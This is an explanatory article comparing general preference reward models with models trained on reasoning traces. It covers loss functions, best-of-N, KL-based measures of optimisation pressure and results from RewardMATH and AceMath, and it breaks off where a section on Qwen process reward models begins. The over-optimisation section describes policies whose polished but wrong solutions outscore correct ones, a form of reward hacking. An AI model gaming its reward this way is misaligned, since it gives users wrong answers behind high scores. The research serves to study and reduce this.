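# Choosing a reward model for reasoning: general preference models and models trained on reasoning traces

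## What reward models are and how they score reasoning

A reward model is a machine-learning model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score for the answer. Developers of large language models use reward models when they need judgements on far more answers than people could read. They usually start from an existing language model and train it on human or automatic judgements until its scores agree with them. The practice developed alongside reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that became widely known with ChatGPT. People compared pairs of answers, a reward model learned to predict which answer they would pick, and developers then trained the language model on the reward model's scores.

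Much of the interest has since moved to reasoning, which here means mathematics, programming and other problems where a model writes out many steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Anyone who needs a reward model for such work can download a preference reward model, which is trained on pairs of answers to many kinds of requests (chat, safety, instruction following), with the preferred answer in each pair labelled. The alternative is a trace-trained reward model, which is trained on reasoning traces labelled for correctness or quality. Training one takes computing time and labelled solutions, so it has to outperform a preference reward model by enough to justify them.

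### Two uses: choosing answers and training models

In best-of-N, a language model writes N answers to the same question, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The model that writes the answers is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Best-of-N does not change the policy. Lambert (2026) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques to apply extra computation to a query.

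In reinforcement learning the scores change the policy. It writes answers to a batch of questions, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The cycle then repeats, often for thousands of batches. Most implementations subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so the policy maximises

reward = score − λ × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

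KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the policy has changed since the start of training. It is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability now and its probability at the start, averaged over answers that the policy now writes. An unchanged policy has a divergence of zero, and λ sets how heavily change is penalized. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists one more use of reward models, filtering synthetic training data, which means choosing answers first and then training on them.

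Reinforcement learning is harder for a reward model than best-of-N, which only requires it to rank answers from an unchanged policy. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that as a policy trains, its outputs move steadily further from the text in the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Researchers call this difference between the training data and the data being scored a distribution shift.

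### Learning from comparisons

Most preference reward models rest on a statistical model of comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden strength, and that the chance of one item beating another depends only on their two strengths. If the reward model gives answer A the score s(A) and answer B the score s(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B)))

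Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the probability that a judge prefers A is 1/(1 + e^−1.5), or about 0.82. Equal scores would give 0.5, and a gap of 3 would give 0.95.

Training adjusts the scores to fit a set of recorded choices. For each pair, the loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

loss = −log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

with natural logarithms throughout. If the judge did choose A, the loss on this pair is −log 0.82, about 0.20. If the judge chose B, it is −log 0.18, about 1.70, and the pair pushes on the two scores roughly four and a half times as hard.

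A Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' scores to calculate the probability that one is preferred. Adding 100 to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. The two answers in a training pair also share a prompt, so training doesn't make scores comparable across questions. The model can rank the better of two wrong proofs first without indicating that both are wrong.

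### Learning from correctness labels

Correctness labels permit a more direct target. An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution. Its trainers mark each solution 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and train the model to output a probability p that the solution is right. The loss is the binary cross-entropy, where y is the label:

loss = −[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

A prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11 when the solution is right and about 2.30 when it is wrong. Training doesn't require pairs of solutions, and each score can be read on its own as an estimate of the probability that the solution is correct.

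Implementations of outcome reward models differ. The version Lambert treats as canonical is trained to predict the whole solution's label after every token (a word or a piece of one). Correct algebra at the start of a failed solution is therefore still labelled 0. Lambert calls the process noisy for related reasons, and adds that some writers use "outcome reward model" for any verifier that predicts whether an answer is correct. This broader sense is more convenient for comparing experiments.

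A process reward model scores each step of a solution. The loss is the same cross-entropy, added up over the steps:

loss = −Σ [ y(i) log p(i) + (1 − y(i)) log(1 − p(i)) ]

Here y(i) is the label of step i, and p(i) is the predicted probability that step i is correct, given the problem and the steps before it. Many implementations add a third label for neutral steps. The labels come from human annotators, stronger language models, or estimates of how often solutions continued from that step reach the correct answer.

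Best-of-N requires one number per solution, so a process reward model also needs a rule for combining its step scores. Lambert lists the mean, the minimum and a weighted sum that favours later steps. The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. For example, if one ten-step solution has nine steps scored 0.95 and one scored 0.10, and another has all ten scored 0.80, the first ranks higher by the mean (0.865 to 0.80) and the second by the minimum (0.80 to 0.10). One false step usually ruins a derivation, which is a reason to use the minimum, but a single mistaken low score can then give a good solution a low total score.

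### One equation, two solutions

The different labels are easiest to compare on a small example, such as two attempts to solve 3(x − 2) = 2x + 5, whose solution is x = 11.

The polished attempt restates the task, numbers its steps and explains each in a full sentence. Step 1 expands the bracket to get 3x − 2 = 2x + 5, which is wrong because the 3 multiplies the 2 as well. Step 2 subtracts 2x from both sides to get x − 2 = 5. Step 3 adds 2 and states the answer, x = 7, neatly on the last line. The terse attempt has only two lines, 3x − 6 = 2x + 5 and x = 11, with no commentary.

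| Kind of label | Polished attempt (x = 7) | Terse attempt (x = 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference of a judge who checks the algebra | rejected | chosen |
| Preference of a judge who goes by presentation | chosen | rejected |
| Outcome label | 0 | 1 |
| Step labels | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

A preference label records only which response won. Even when a careful judge picks a short response, the label does not show whether it won for being correct or for being short. A reward model can distinguish these reasons only by training on many pairs in which correctness and style vary independently. If the training set contains many hurried judgements, the model learns from those too.

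The outcome label makes clear what counts, but it gives the whole polished attempt a 0, including two valid manipulations. Step labels locate the error, though they depend on a convention because steps 2 and 3 follow correctly from a false line. According to Lambert, step labels typically concern the correctness of the step and need not show whether the solution is still on the right path. Under this lenient convention the labels are 0, 1, 1, and a process reward model that predicted them perfectly would still give the polished attempt a mean score of 0.67. A stricter annotator would label all three steps 0. Pan and colleagues describe the same weakness in trained models, where later steps can score highly despite an early error when the loss treats each step as a separate classification problem.

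### Data, unit and form

Descriptions of reward models often run together three decisions that a developer can make separately.

- The training data can be general preferences or labelled reasoning traces.
- The unit that receives a score can be the whole solution or the single step.
- The score can come out as a bare number or by way of a written assessment.

A discriminative reward model outputs only a score, usually from a small layer that replaces the language model's word-predicting layer. A generative reward model writes an assessment, and a program reads the score from the text or from the probability the model gives to a word such as "Yes". Developers can get a generative reward model by prompting an existing language model or by training one to judge.

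The loss used to train a reward model does not show what kind of data it was trained on. A developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one to the same problem, label the correct one "chosen", and train with the Bradley-Terry formula. Lambert traces much of the confusion over outcome reward models to papers that did this, and classes the result as a Bradley-Terry model because of how it learns. Judged by its data, though, it is a trace-trained reward model. Similarly, if a generative model trained on solutions beats a discriminative model trained on general preferences, readers cannot attribute the gain to the data alone, because the models also differ in type.

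Reviewers disagree about whether generative reward models, which write out an assessment, perform better. Liu and colleagues conclude in their survey that they generally do, probably because they use the language model's ability to reason in text, though they cost more to run and are harder to train. Lambert writes that they tend to score lower than existing reward models on tests of reward models. The two may disagree partly because the survey is about reasoning, while Lambert is writing about reward modelling in general.

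### How general are general preferences?

Many "general" preference datasets contain a lot of mathematics and code. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) assembled 81,973 preference pairs from public sources for *Skywork-Reward*. At least 29,657 of them (36%) are mathematics and 8,193 (10%) are coding. Most of the pairs come from Magpie, a family of synthetic datasets, from which the team deliberately kept the top-scoring 30% of the mathematics pairs and of the code pairs, but only the top 10% of everything else.

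Later datasets follow the same pattern but contain a larger share of code. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million pairs, of which 32.7% are coding, 7.5% mathematics and 2.2% other reasoning. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) contains 40,476 human-annotated samples, of which 21.9% are code and 12.2% are science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

A preference reward model may well have been trained on thousands of worked solutions, but the labels on those solutions may not be reliable. For the Magpie pairs, an earlier reward model called ArmoRM scored five answers to each prompt, without comparing them with a known answer. The highest-scoring answer was labelled "chosen" and the lowest "rejected". *RM-R1* (2025), a paper on reward models that reason before they judge, leaves one Magpie portion out of its training mix to avoid teaching spurious correlations.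 That portion makes up about 30% of the Skywork set and is mainly mathematics and code. *RM-R1* replaces it with 8,000 code pairs built around deliberate bugs and 10,000 step-wise mathematics pairs. For the 40-million-pair set, human annotators had to have code executed before judging whether it was correct, but they labelled only a small part of the set.

The best way to distinguish a general preference model from one trained on reasoning traces is by the source of its training labels, which may be a person's preference, another model's score, or a check on whether the reasoning holds. The subject matter of the training set is a poor guide.

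### Over-optimisation and how to measure pressure

A reward model's score is a proxy for quality, so selecting strongly enough for high scores ends up favouring outputs whose scores are too high. Over-optimisation is the point at which raising the score no longer improves true quality, or makes it worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, link it to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Over-optimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones by the same measure. In over-optimisation, the score keeps rising on new examples too, but it no longer tracks true quality.

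In the algebra case, for example, suppose a reward model mostly rewards correctness but adds a small bonus for polish. With two or three samples, the bonus will seldom determine which scores highest, but with 256 there is a fair chance that one wrong solution is polished enough to outscore every right one.

Gao and colleagues work out the simplest version, in which the score equals true quality plus independent noise and both are normally distributed. Each extra point of score then raises quality, on average, by the variance of quality divided by the sum of the two variances. If the variances are equal, quality rises half as much as the score. Quality never falls as the score rises in this version, but Gao and colleagues did observe it falling, so either the noise in real reward models breaks these assumptions or something besides noise is involved.

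To study the effect, researchers need a measure of how hard they are pressing. For best-of-N the usual one is the divergence between the answers that selection returns and the answers that the policy writes unaided:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

To derive the formula, let u be the fraction of the policy's possible answers that score below a given answer. For a random answer, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N samples has u below t only if all N samples do, which has probability t^N. Selection therefore multiplies the likelihood of an answer at position u by N × u^(N−1). Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected answers gives the formula.

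The result is zero at N = 1, about 1.8 nats (units based on natural logarithms) at N = 16 and about 4.5 at N = 256. Pressure grows slowly with N, reaching only about 10 nats in the largest run by Gao and colleagues, where N = 60,000. The measure works within one method, and they fitted curves of quality against divergence for best-of-N and for reinforcement learning. They warn against using it to compare the two, because reinforcement learning produces far more divergence for a similar amount of optimisation.

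*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence, which can be much smaller. In the paper's counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-N returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2^N, and the divergence stays below log 2, about 0.69, however large N becomes. The formula is close when each output is so improbable that the N samples are unlikely to contain duplicates. The paper bounds the error by 2N(N − 1)δ, where δ is an upper bound on the probability of any one output. At N = 256, that guarantees an error under 0.01 nats if no output is likelier than about one in 13 million. Long reasoning traces will often meet this condition because any exact wording is improbable, but a short solution that the policy is nearly certain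 to produce will not. The divergence can also be much smaller than the formula's value when measured over final answers alone, since a problem may have only a few.

### Rule-based checkers and what they miss

Some problems can be scored by a rule-based checker, a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs tests, with no learned judgement. In one of Lambert's examples, the problem is to sum the primes below 20. The checker extracts the number from the end of the response and returns a reward of 1 if it is 77. In another, the problem is to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and the checker runs it on a few inputs with known outputs. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 were the first models trained successfully with reinforcement learning on such rewards. Most training of this kind on mathematics and code uses no reward model, and Lambert says this is because over-optimisation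 is less of a danger there.

Checkers depend on existing problems with reference solutions, as the survey by Liu and colleagues observes. That is tolerable in training, where a developer can choose the problems, but it rules most checkers out for best-of-N on a new mathematics question, which has no reference solution. Code that comes with its own tests is an exception. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) add in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that creative writing, open-ended questions and complex agent tasks may have several valid outcomes and no deterministic test. They write that learned scores extend to those tasks but remain proxies for the intended objective.

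Checkers also test only the final answer, not the working. A third attempt at the equation might expand the bracket wrongly to 3x − 2, miscopy the right-hand side as 2x + 9, and still arrive at the correct answer, x = 11. It would pass the check and earn a 1 from any outcome label that depends on the final answer. Detecting the wrong expansion would require checking the line where it occurs. Pan and colleagues give correct answers reached through incorrect reasoning as the motive for process reward models. A single pass or fail is also a problem when an attempt fails, because in a trace of a hundred steps it doesn't indicate which step the policy should change.

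## General preference models on mathematics: RewardMATH and AceMath

For much of 2024, the usual test for reward models was RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with one better and one worse answer. Several general preference models picked the right solution to its mathematics problems about 95% of the time or more, so developers who went by test scores had little reason to train a special reward model for mathematics. Researchers then found that the same models did far worse when right and wrong solutions looked alike. This raised the question of whether a preference reward model recognises correct reasoning or only something that tends to accompany it. Those models are now old, and developers have since trained general models on much larger datasets, but later work still had to answer that question.

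### How style gave the answer away

*RewardBench* (2024) took its mathematics problems from MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. It paired the human-written reference solution to each problem with a wrong solution from a fine-tuned version of GPT-4. These wrong solutions came from PRM800K, a dataset of machine-written solutions with steps labelled by people. A reward model gets a pair right if it gives the reference solution the higher score, so guessing gets 50% right on average.

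Every right solution therefore came from a person and every wrong one from a machine. People skip steps that they can do in their heads, and their solutions were shorter. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, counted an average of 218.9 tokens in the human solutions and 407.1 in the machine-written ones. One of the RewardBench problems they reproduce asks for the smallest k that makes 240k a perfect cube. The human solution factorises 240 and gives k = 900 in two lines (240 × 900 is 216,000, or 60 cubed). The machine's solution has eight numbered steps in the first person, drops a factor of 2 in the second step, and arrives at 225. A judge could pick the right solution by checking the factorisation or by choosing the shorter text.

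Formatting was an even better clue to the right solution. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, noticed that the right solution always gave its final answer in a LaTeX box, while the wrong one always put it under the heading "# Answer". A program that looked only for the box would have scored 100%. When they swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, accuracy fell in one case from over 95% to 73%. Even 73% may overstate how well the model judges mathematics, since the swap leaves the differences in length and wording in place.

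### One right solution against nine wrong ones

*Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, October 2024) introduced a replacement called RewardMATH. It keeps the MATH problems, but GPT-4 rewrote the human solution to each one, so the correct solutions are now machine-written too. Each correct solution is compared with nine wrong ones from a range of language models. When the same researchers reused this design in 2025, the wrong solutions came from models including GPT-4o and the much smaller Gemma-7B.

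According to the project page of *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, using nine wrong solutions guards against hasty generalisation, because a reward model can rank a correct solution above a single wrong one for reasons unrelated to the mathematics. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, presented at ICLR 2025, also supports this choice. It reported that, on a fixed budget, a test of reward models gains more from extra responses to each prompt than from extra prompts.

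RewardMATH has two measures. Top-rank accuracy is the share of problems on which the right solution outscores all nine wrong ones. Mean reciprocal rank is the average, over all problems, of 1 divided by the right solution's rank, so a problem counts for 1 if the right solution comes first, 1/2 if it comes second and 1/10 if it comes last. If the right solution comes first, second, second and tenth on four problems, top-rank accuracy is 25% and mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.1)/4, or 0.525. A reward model that scored at random would average 10% on top-rank accuracy and about 0.29 on mean reciprocal rank.

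The same models scored very differently on the two tests. *AceMath* (Liu, Chen and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2024) gives the fullest side-by-side list of scores. It takes most of them from the RewardMATH paper and adds some of its own.

| Reward model | Kind | RewardBench mathematics (%) | RewardMATH, top rank (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | general | 98.7 | 20.5 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B | general | 96.9 | 22.2 |
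| InternLM2-20B | general | 95.1 | 34.0 |
| InternLM2-7B | general | 94.9 | 37.3 |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | process | 94.4 | 17.2 |
| Skywork-o1 7B | process | 78.5 | 51.3 |
| GPT-4o as a judge | prompted | 72.5 | 26.0 |
| Guessing | – | 50.0 | 10.0 |

The models' ranking changes as well as their scores. ArmoRM leads on the old test and comes near the bottom on the new one, while the Skywork process model does the reverse. *AceMath* suggests that the process model lost points on RewardBench because human-written solutions leave out the steps it was trained to score.

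According to the RewardMATH project page, Oasst-rm-2.1, a small general model near the top of RewardBench, scored lower on RewardMATH than Beaver-7B, which came last on RewardBench. In the 2025 figures from Kim and colleagues, the two models scored 7.0% and 7.2%, a negligible difference, and both did worse than guessing.

Apart from the GPT-4 family, most language models prompted to act as judges scored close to zero. They gave many solutions the same mark, and a tie for first place counts as a failure, so their low scores partly reflect a coarse marking scale.

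### How much of the drop comes from having nine rivals

Accuracy was bound to fall somewhat, because the reward model has to score the correct solution above nine incorrect ones instead of one. If it gets each comparison right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all nine right with probability p^9. A model that kept its 95% accuracy per pair would therefore still have ranked the correct solution first on about 63% of the problems.

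Errors are unlikely to be independent, but accuracy of 95% per pair still guarantees a top-rank accuracy of at least 55%. The chance of losing at least one of nine comparisons can't exceed the sum of the nine separate chances, which is 9 × 0.05 = 0.45. The general models reached only 20 to 37%, so their accuracy per pair must have fallen below 95%.

The 2025 paper by Kim and colleagues shows by how much. They scored 14 reward models on 16 versions of the test, some of which change only one solution in the pair. In the table below, the first column of figures is for RewardBench's own pair. The second replaces only the right solution, with a step-by-step version that GPT-4o wrote from the human one. The third replaces only the wrong solution, with one drawn at random from the varied pool of models. The fourth replaces both but keeps a single wrong solution, and the last uses all nine.

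| Reward model | Old pair | New right solution | New wrong solution | Both new | Both new, nine rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM 8B | 98.7 | 87.8 | 73.4 | 67.5 | 20.5 |
| Skywork-Reward 8B (v0.2) | 97.8 | 98.1 | 66.4 | 68.9 | 20.1 |
| InternLM2-7B | 94.9 | 79.3 | 88.5 | 75.1 | 37.3 |
| GRM-Gemma-2B | 66.9 | 98.4 | 27.3 | 42.8 | 5.0 |
| Oasst-rm-2.1 1.4B | 95.1 | 20.2 | 79.5 | 50.6 | 7.0 |
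| Skywork-o1 7B (process) | 79.9 | 80.0 | 87.1 | 86.1 | 55.1 |
| Math-Shepherd 7B (process) | 81.4 | 68.7 | 64.7 | 48.2 | 15.7 |

ArmoRM picks the correct solution in 98.7% of the old pairs and 67.5% of the new ones. Its accuracy falls another 47 points when the correct solution is compared with nine incorrect solutions instead of one. This second drop is larger than the first, but it was only possible because accuracy per pair was already low. At 98.7% accuracy per pair, ArmoRM would have failed against nine incorrect solutions at most about 12% of the time.

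Adding more incorrect solutions lowers accuracy less than it would if errors were independent. With independent errors, ArmoRM's 67.5% accuracy per pair would give a top-rank accuracy of 3%, but its actual top-rank accuracy was 20.5%. For InternLM2-7B, the expected figure is 8% and the actual figure was 37.3%. Errors evidently cluster, with some correct solutions scoring below many incorrect ones and others scoring above all of them.

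The middle columns show that different models relied on different clues. Skywork-Reward kept its 98% accuracy when GPT-4o rewrote the right solution, but fell to 66% when the wrong solution came from other models, so it must have penalized some feature of the original GPT-4 texts. Oasst-rm-2.1 relied on the human wording of the right solutions, and its accuracy dropped from 95% to 20% when that wording was removed. GRM-Gemma-2B scored below chance when both solutions were new, but 98.4% when a rewritten right solution was paired with one of the original wrong ones.

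Style may not account for all of this. A new wrong solution contains a different mistake as well as different wording, and the mistakes of GPT-4o or Claude could be harder to spot than those of the original GPT-4 variant. But rewriting only the right solution leaves the mistake unchanged, and that alone lowered ArmoRM's score by 11 points, InternLM2-7B's by 16 and Oasst-rm-2.1's by 75. The format swap by Wu and colleagues also keeps the mistake, and it lowered scores by up to about 22 points, so style is a large part of the explanation for at least some models.

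Math-Shepherd, which was trained on automatically labelled steps, suggests that training on reasoning traces is not enough to make a reward model accurate. It gets 48.2% when both solutions are new, no better than chance. Its score on the old pairs also fell from 94.4% in the first table to 81.4% in the second, probably because the rule for combining step scores changed. For the 2025 paper, Kim and colleagues took the geometric mean of the step scores to remove a bias that comes from multiplying them. Ten steps scored 0.95 each multiply to 0.60, while two such steps multiply to 0.90, although the average step is equally good. Multiplication therefore favours short solutions, which were usually the correct ones in RewardBench.

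### How AceMath's reward model was trained

Of the two 2024 papers, *AceMath* is the more constructive, because Liu and colleagues also trained their own reward models and published the recipe. They started with 350,000 mathematics problems and had 14 language models write four solutions to each. The models included small and large members of the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families. This variety kept the reward models from learning to use any one model's style as a proxy for correctness.

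A program then marked each solution right or wrong by comparing its final answer with a reference answer from GPT-4o-mini. A solution therefore counted as right if its final answer matched GPT-4o-mini's, regardless of the working.

The program also made mistakes, such as marking 0.5 wrong when the reference answer was 1/2. To keep such cases out, the team ranked all the solutions with an existing mathematics reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B. They drew their right examples from the 14 highest-scoring right solutions to a problem and their wrong examples from the 14 lowest-scoring wrong ones. Correct solutions mislabeled as wrong tend to score high, so this rule usually excludes them. However, it also excludes the most convincing wrong solutions, which are the most important ones for training a reward model.

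Each problem has six solutions, divided as evenly as possible between right and wrong. The team dropped problems that every model had solved or that none had. They added 2,000 multiple-choice problems with short, plain solutions, because models tend to answer briefly when the prompt contains brief examples. They also added 30,000 problems with solutions by their own AceMath language models, whose output the reward model would have to judge. The final set has 356,000 problems and about 2.1 million solutions.

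For the loss they used a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that compares every right solution with every wrong one. If k of the six solutions are right, then

loss = −[1 / (k(6 − k))] × Σ log [1 / (1 + e^−(s(right) − s(wrong)))]

where the sum runs over all k(6 − k) pairs. With three right and three wrong there are nine comparisons, and the model needs to score only six solutions to make them all. The result is an outcome reward model trained on reasoning traces with a loss borrowed from preference learning.

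The team then changed one ingredient at a time and measured the effect on best-of-8 accuracy, averaged over seven datasets. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 67.41% on this measure.

- Training on one pair at a time gave 67.33%, practically the same, but took 3.7 times as long.
- Two losses that predict correctness directly, cross-entropy classification and regression, both came in slightly lower, at 66.8 to 66.9%.
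- Picking solutions at random instead of by score gave 67.07%.
- Starting from Qwen's mathematics model instead of AceMath's own gave 66.93%.

These effects are small. The largest is about 0.6 points, though at 72 billion parameters the switch to cross-entropy lowered the score by 0.9 points. A developer who copied the data but got all of these choices wrong would probably still come close to the published result. The paper has no ablation that trains the same starting model on general preferences instead, which is the comparison that matters most for choosing between kinds of reward model.

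### Best-of-8 on seven datasets

To compare their reward model with others, the NVIDIA team had eight language models each write eight solutions to every problem. They drew eight of the 64 solutions at random, had the reward model choose one, and repeated this with 100 random seeds. Two baselines need no reward model. Majority voting takes the most common final answer among the eight. The oracle counts a problem as solved if any of the eight solutions is right, so its score is the highest any selector could achieve.

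| Dataset | Majority vote | InternLM2-7B | Skywork-Reward 27B | AceMath 7B | AceMath 72B | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 96.2 | 95.3 | 95.9 | 96.7 | 97.2 | 98.9 |
| MATH500 (competition) | 83.1 | 79.0 | 74.9 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 91.8 |
| Minerva Math (undergraduate) | 41.2 | 36.3 | 39.4 | 42.0 | 45.1 | 56.2 |
| Gaokao 2023 (college entry) | 68.2 | 67.5 | 67.0 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 82.1 |
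| OlympiadBench | 42.7 | 40.5 | 39.1 | 46.8 | 49.2 | 59.0 |
| College Math | 45.0 | 43.9 | 45.5 | 46.4 | 46.8 | 56.4 |
| MMLU STEM | 78.2 | 75.4 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 87.0 | 96.2 |
| Average | 65.0 | 62.5 | 62.8 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 77.2 |

All four general models in the comparison scored lower on average than majority voting, which picks the most common answer and needs no reward model. The two not shown are Skywork-Reward 8B at 62.3% and InternLM2-20B at 61.3%. Majority voting requires final answers that a program can match, so it doesn't work for proofs or essays.

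AceMath's 7B reward model beat the best general model by 4.6 points and voting by 2.5. It closed a fifth of the gap between voting and the oracle, and the 72B model closed a little over a third. On solutions by AceMath's own 7B language model, the 72B reward model's accuracy rose from 72.6% with eight candidates to 74.4% with 128, so over-optimisation hadn't yet begun.

Part of the gap may come from AceMath's training data. The NVIDIA team used data derived from GSM8K and MATH but not from the other five datasets. On those five alone, AceMath 7B still leads the best general model by 4.1 points, so familiarity with the problems explains little of the gap. AceMath's familiarity with the solutions could explain more, because at least four of the eight language models that wrote the test solutions (two Llama models, DeepSeek-Math and Mathstral) had also written solutions for its training set.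 The general models did not have this advantage.

AceMath's reward models also started from language models that were already very good at mathematics, which could matter as much as the labels. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) compared how well eight open models from the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families solve MATH problems with how well they do on RewardMATH, and found a correlation of 0.83. It concluded that a strong reasoning model can serve as a strong reward model with no extra training. The sample is small, and model size may explain some of the correlation, since bigger models tend to be better at most things. Still, if models that are better at solving problems are also better at judging solutions, some of AceMath's lead comes from the models it started with.

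The label "general" is loose in this comparison, too. *AceMath* points out that half of Skywork-Reward's training data is mathematics, though only 36% can be confirmed from the dataset's own listing. So these general models were trained on plenty of worked solutions. Their training data mostly lacked solutions from many different writers with labels that depended on the final answer.

The main exception to the pattern is InternLM2-7B, a general model that came first among all the models tested on RewardMATH in 2024, including the process reward models. The project page calls it a robust reward model for mathematical reasoning. Its developers had tried to prevent reward hacking, but that doesn't explain the result, because ArmoRM's developers had too, and ArmoRM scored 20.5%. Size doesn't explain it either, since the 20B version did slightly worse.

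InternLM2-7B's lead is also narrower than the first results implied. On the seven datasets, it is the best of the four general models on MATH500, the source of RewardMATH's problems, but its average is lower than Skywork-Reward 27B's. AceMath's 7B model, which is about the same size, scored 57.8% on RewardMATH, compared with 37.3% for InternLM2-7B. Still, InternLM2-7B beat Math-Shepherd by 20 points, which shows that a general model can beat one trained on reasoning traces and that developers should compare particular models before they settle on a category.

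### Shifts in the style of responses

The AceMath recipe tries to reduce distribution shift by training on diverse, model-written solutions, which the team says "mitigate, though not entirely eliminate" the problem. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of shift: one in the steps, because models of different families and sizes solve the same problem in different ways, and one in the questions, because their difficulty varies between datasets.

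The survey by Liu and colleagues gives an example of the first kind. Llama models tend to write a few well-structured steps, while Qwen models write at greater length and show more of their deliberation, so a reward model trained on Qwen's solutions may misjudge Llama's. The survey also cites two experiments. In one, by Levine and others, a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7% when the researchers replaced some words in the responses with random ones, but only to 70.3% when they translated the prompts into other languages. Random words imitate a new style only crudely. The other experiment, by Lin and others, used responses from a different policy, and accuracy fell by up to 7% for implicit reward models, which compute their scores from the probabilities of a preference-trained language model.

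Solutions from another model can differ in quality as well as style, and the reward model's training labels may then mislead. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) describes reward models that were trained on a Mistral model's solutions and then used to choose among another model's solutions. They helped less on MATH than when Mistral wrote the candidates, and the outcome reward models lost accuracy. The paper attributes the smaller gain to the labels, which record whether Mistral could finish a solution from a given step. A sound step that was too hard for Mistral to build on gets a low label, so the reward model learns to give such steps low scores even when a stronger model writes them.

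Wu and colleagues tried a remedy that needs no new labels. They had a language model paraphrase each training response and added a penalty whenever the reward model scored the two versions differently:

loss = (s(y) − label)² + 10 × (s(y) − s(paraphrase of y))²

They trained on HelpSteer2, a dataset of open-ended conversations, then tested the model on RewardBench prompts and answers altered in ways that preserved their meaning or correct ranking. On the reasoning part, which covers mathematics and code, an ordinary reward model's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 65.9%, while accuracy with the penalty fell from 84.9% to 69.1%. Some alterations were deliberately misleading, such as adding the comment "# bad" to every line of correct code, so drops in ordinary use should be smaller. Paraphrasing alone lowered either model's accuracy on the reasoning part by only about 5 points, and the penalty didn't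 reduce that drop.

### Harder questions

The effect of difficulty is clear in *ProcessBench* (2024), which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on solutions that contain an error and its accuracy on solutions that don't, so a model can't score well by calling everything correct.

| Dataset, roughly in order of difficulty | Math-Shepherd | GPT-4o |
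|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 47.9 | 79.2 |
| MATH | 29.5 | 63.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 24.8 | 51.4 |
| Omni-MATH | 23.8 | 53.5 |

Math-Shepherd's score halves between grade-school and olympiad problems. Most of the drop comes from finding errors, where its accuracy falls from 32.4% on GSM8K to 14.2% on Omni-MATH. Its accuracy on correct solutions falls proportionally less, from 91.7% to 73.0%. But GPT-4o also loses about a third of its score, and it wasn't trained as a reward model on the easy datasets. Harder solutions are harder for anyone to check, so only the part of Math-Shepherd's loss beyond GPT-4o's looks like a consequence of what it was trained on.

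More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily close the gap. The NVIDIA team trained reward models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on increasing amounts of data and measured their accuracy. On GSM8K, models of every size improved steadily. On Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and MMLU STEM, the 14B and 32B models improved, but the smallest ones hardly did.

Training on easy problems can still help with hard ones. Liu and colleagues' survey describes work by Sun and others in which process reward models trained only on easier problems improved results on harder ones by 8 to 10% over majority voting. The researchers used weighted voting, which adds up the scores of all the solutions that share a final answer, so the reward model could improve the result without identifying the single best solution. Reinforcement learning with such a model's scores reached 34.0% on the hard problems, compared with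 31.4% for fine-tuning on the full set of worked solutions, including those to hard problems. Kim and colleagues tested 14 models in 2025, including one released from this work that was trained on the three easiest of MATH's levels. It picked the right solution from a pair 59.1% of the time when both were machine-written, and ranked the right solution first out of ten on 16.4% of the problems.

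## Training on labelled steps: the Qwen process reward models

AceMath trained its reward model on labels for whole solutions. Labels for single steps cost much more, and the first two large experiments gave conflicting results on whether they are worth the expense.

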